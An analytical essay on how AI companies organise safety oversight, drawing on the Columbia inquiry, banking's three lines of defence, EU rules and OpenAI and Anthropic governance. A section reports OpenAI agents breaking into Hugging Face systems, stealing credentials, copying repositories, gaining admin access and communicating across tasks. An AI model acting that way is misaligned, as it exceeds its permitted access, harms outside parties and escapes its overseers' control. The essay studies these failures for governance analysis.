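The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers saw the strike on video the next day and made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers did not obtain the pictures. According to a NASA table of the investigation's findings, managers already believed that foam was harmless and required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Safety representatives attended the important meetings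 but "were passive".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces part of the problem to money. After Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission recommended a safety office that would report directly to the head of NASA and be independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created a headquarters office within months, but did not give its head direct authority over safety work across the agency. Although the office looked independent on a chart, safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA had not changed it when Columbia was lost in 2003, almost 17 years after the office was created.

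The board recommended an independent technical authority, made up of engineers who would:

- set the technical requirements for the shuttle
- have the sole power to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement
- decide which events counted as abnormal
- check for themselves that the shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The aviation reporter Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". At an AI company, the closest thing to a waiver is a decision to release a model that has missed a safety target.

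The investigation also supports embedding. The board found that the engineers who analysed the safety of the whole shuttle were too far from mainstream engineering to affect the shuttle's design. It admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, not a separate group of inspectors. The authority it proposed would have resembled the third arrangement in the invented example, with experts who know the machine in detail but aren't responsible for the launch date.

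The board compared NASA with organisations that had better records. The Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had helped keep the failure rate of Air Force launches to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets, budgets and crews may have differed too, so the independent checks may explain only part of the gap.

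An accident investigation can show how a warning got lost in one organisation, but not how often the same arrangement works, because nobody investigates safe flights in the same depth.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies combine closeness and independence through a model called the three lines of defence:

- **First line:** the people who run the business and take its risks. They are also responsible for controlling those risks every day.
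- **Second line:** risk and compliance staff, who set standards, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions.
- **Third line:** internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

In an AI company, the first line would be the engineers who train a model and build its safeguards. The second line would be the people who judge whether the tests and safeguards are good enough, and auditors would check whether those people had followed the company's rules. The company could embed the safety engineers in research or product teams while keeping the second line and the auditors separate.

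The three lines of defense model has a poor record in banking, the industry that used it most. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had given banks a false sense of security, because responsibilities were blurred and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Kroll and colleagues describe a related danger, that employees treat risk management as an end in itself and it no longer reduces risk. For example, a second-line team that reviews 200 documents a month may look busy without having changed any launches.

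### Legal rules on independence and audits

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies a version of this model to systemic risks. Its chapter on safety and security asks companies that sign it to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** belongs to the board or one of its committees.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as a head of research.
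- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be in charge of research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to internal auditors or an equivalent group, with help from outsiders where appropriate.

Under the Code, companies should also give these people enough money, staff and information. The Code allows a company to keep its safety researchers under the head of research, as OpenAI has done since July 2026, but another executive must then do the monitoring.

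Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further in protecting the person who does the monitoring. It applies to companies that run online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and Instagram. Each company must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority, resources and access to the company's top management body. The head of compliance reports directly to that body, can warn it about risks, and can't be removed without its approval. The head must also make sure that the company identifies and properly reports the risks the Act covers, including harm to children and to people's mental well-being.

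This law might help researchers establish cause, which was difficult in the bank studies. The first large platforms had to comply from August 2023, whether they were cautious or reckless. Researchers could compare the harms these platforms measured before and after that date with the harms measured by platforms just below 45 million users. However, the large platforms also had to start assessing risks and paying for yearly outside audits. Any of these duties could increase measurement, so the comparison would be a better test of all the duties together than of Article 41 alone.

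An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first such requirement in any American state. An outside auditor doesn't depend on the company's managers for promotion, but may still want them to hire it again the next year. Auditors also need specific promises to check, and OpenAI's framework has none for manipulation.

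### OpenAI's two committees

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group acts as a second line of defense. It assesses other people's tests and safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations.

Its members are employees. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leaders rotate and serve one-year terms, to balance experience with fresh perspectives. Rotation can stop a group from becoming set in its ways, but it could also make a leader reluctant to oppose an executive who may be their manager a year later. The framework did not name the members, so outsiders could not tell how many worked on products.

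OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more separate from the business. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included chief executive Sam Altman and several senior staff. That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

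OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards and stop a release. Its powers come partly from agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors those agreements, explains that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

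The committee has used some of this power. In the trial between Elon Musk and Altman, Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee caught problems that the staff had missed.

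Not For Private Gain identifies two main weaknesses: the members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. A part-time director who wants to question a test result may therefore have to rely on the employees who ran the test. In September 2026, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most foundation directors were overseeing company decisions for which they were also responsible.

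The agreements required OpenAI to add at least one more director who sits only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano, who can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The committee therefore has a member who can understand a technical report without much help, though Christiano will still need access to the data behind it.

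### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic gives more formal power to one employee, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally decides on releases together with the chief executive.

But the officer may be less independent. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, was also Anthropic's chief science officer. He therefore knew the models very well and had great influence, as the argument for embedding recommends, but he also shared responsibility for the research he was supposed to check. If the officer still has a leading role in research, the EU Code would require someone else to do the monitoring.

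The Long-Term Benefit Trust is outside Anthropic's management, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic created the trust to choose a growing share of its directors, which gives it influence over the people who supervise the chief executive. A release needs the trustees' approval only when Anthropic's case for it depends heavily on what competitors have done. An independent check is sensible there because fear of falling behind is one of the strongest reasons to excuse a risk. But if Anthropic misjudged a danger for another reason, such as a badly designed test, the trustees might never see the decision.

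### The attack on Hugging Face

Not For Private Gain summarises the damage OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. About 700 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's live servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police.

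OpenAI had seen warning signs. In May, one of its teams noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted the tests three days later.

This case for independence is weaker than it first appears. People who wanted the tests to continue apparently decided whether they were safe, and two employees had warned executives about weak security months earlier. But OpenAI has not explained which managers made the decisions in June and July, or whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier problems. The merger of safety with research is unlikely to have caused those decisions, since they came before or around the time it happened.

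The dangerous activity in the attack was a safety test, which raises a problem that neither argument addresses directly. Staff who run such a test are taking a risk themselves and may be as reluctant to stop as a product manager with a launch date. The three-lines model would put them in the first line, however independent their department was, and someone else would need the power to shut the test down.

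### The August slowdown and a cancelled release

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By then the same person led safety and research, and news reports said the company had broken up its Preparedness team, though OpenAI denied this. The slowdown shows that a company can act on bad news even when safety and research are merged.

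The pause is not strong evidence for the new structure either, because almost any structure might have produced a pause in those weeks. OpenAI had written the threshold in April 2025, under different managers, the attack on Hugging Face had just shown what an advanced model could do, and legislators and journalists were watching. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had to improvise the safeguards because its framework had never specified any for the Critical level. An independent team with time to question the framework might have noticed that gap in 2025.

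OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a merged team can stop a release. According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Preparedness Framework had no threshold for models that act against their developers' intentions, so the company was not simply applying its published rule for severe risks. The people who understood the problem best worked beside the researchers who had trained the model, which is what Mark Chen had said the merger would achieve.

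This case also calls for caution. OpenAI already had a powerful model on sale, so shelving the next version was probably easier than cancelling its only flagship would have been. The public learns about the releases that a company stops, but not about the objections that managers overruled. It is also still unclear who had the final say.

### Three dismissals in October

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside safety organisation. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter disputing the company's claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another council that advises on the company's mission.

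*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

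OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Either account could be true, or parts of both. Information about weaknesses in a company's systems can help an attacker, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control who receives it, even when the recipient is a respected evaluator. But an outside investigation depends on employees who are willing to talk. To judge the case fairly, an outsider would need to see the policy and what the researchers sent, and to know whether the company had tolerated similar messages from others.

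The effect on other staff depends only partly on who is right. The three wrote that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If employees don't know what they are allowed to say, some will keep quiet about things they could share. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator.

A separate reporting line might not have saved the researchers' jobs, because an independent head of safety could also dismiss someone for sharing secrets. Even Article 41 protects only the head of compliance, not the staff below. A more direct protection would be to require the Safety and Security Committee to review the evidence itself and approve any dismissal of someone working with an outside safety investigation. The committee would need its own staff to do this, and there is no public sign that it has any.
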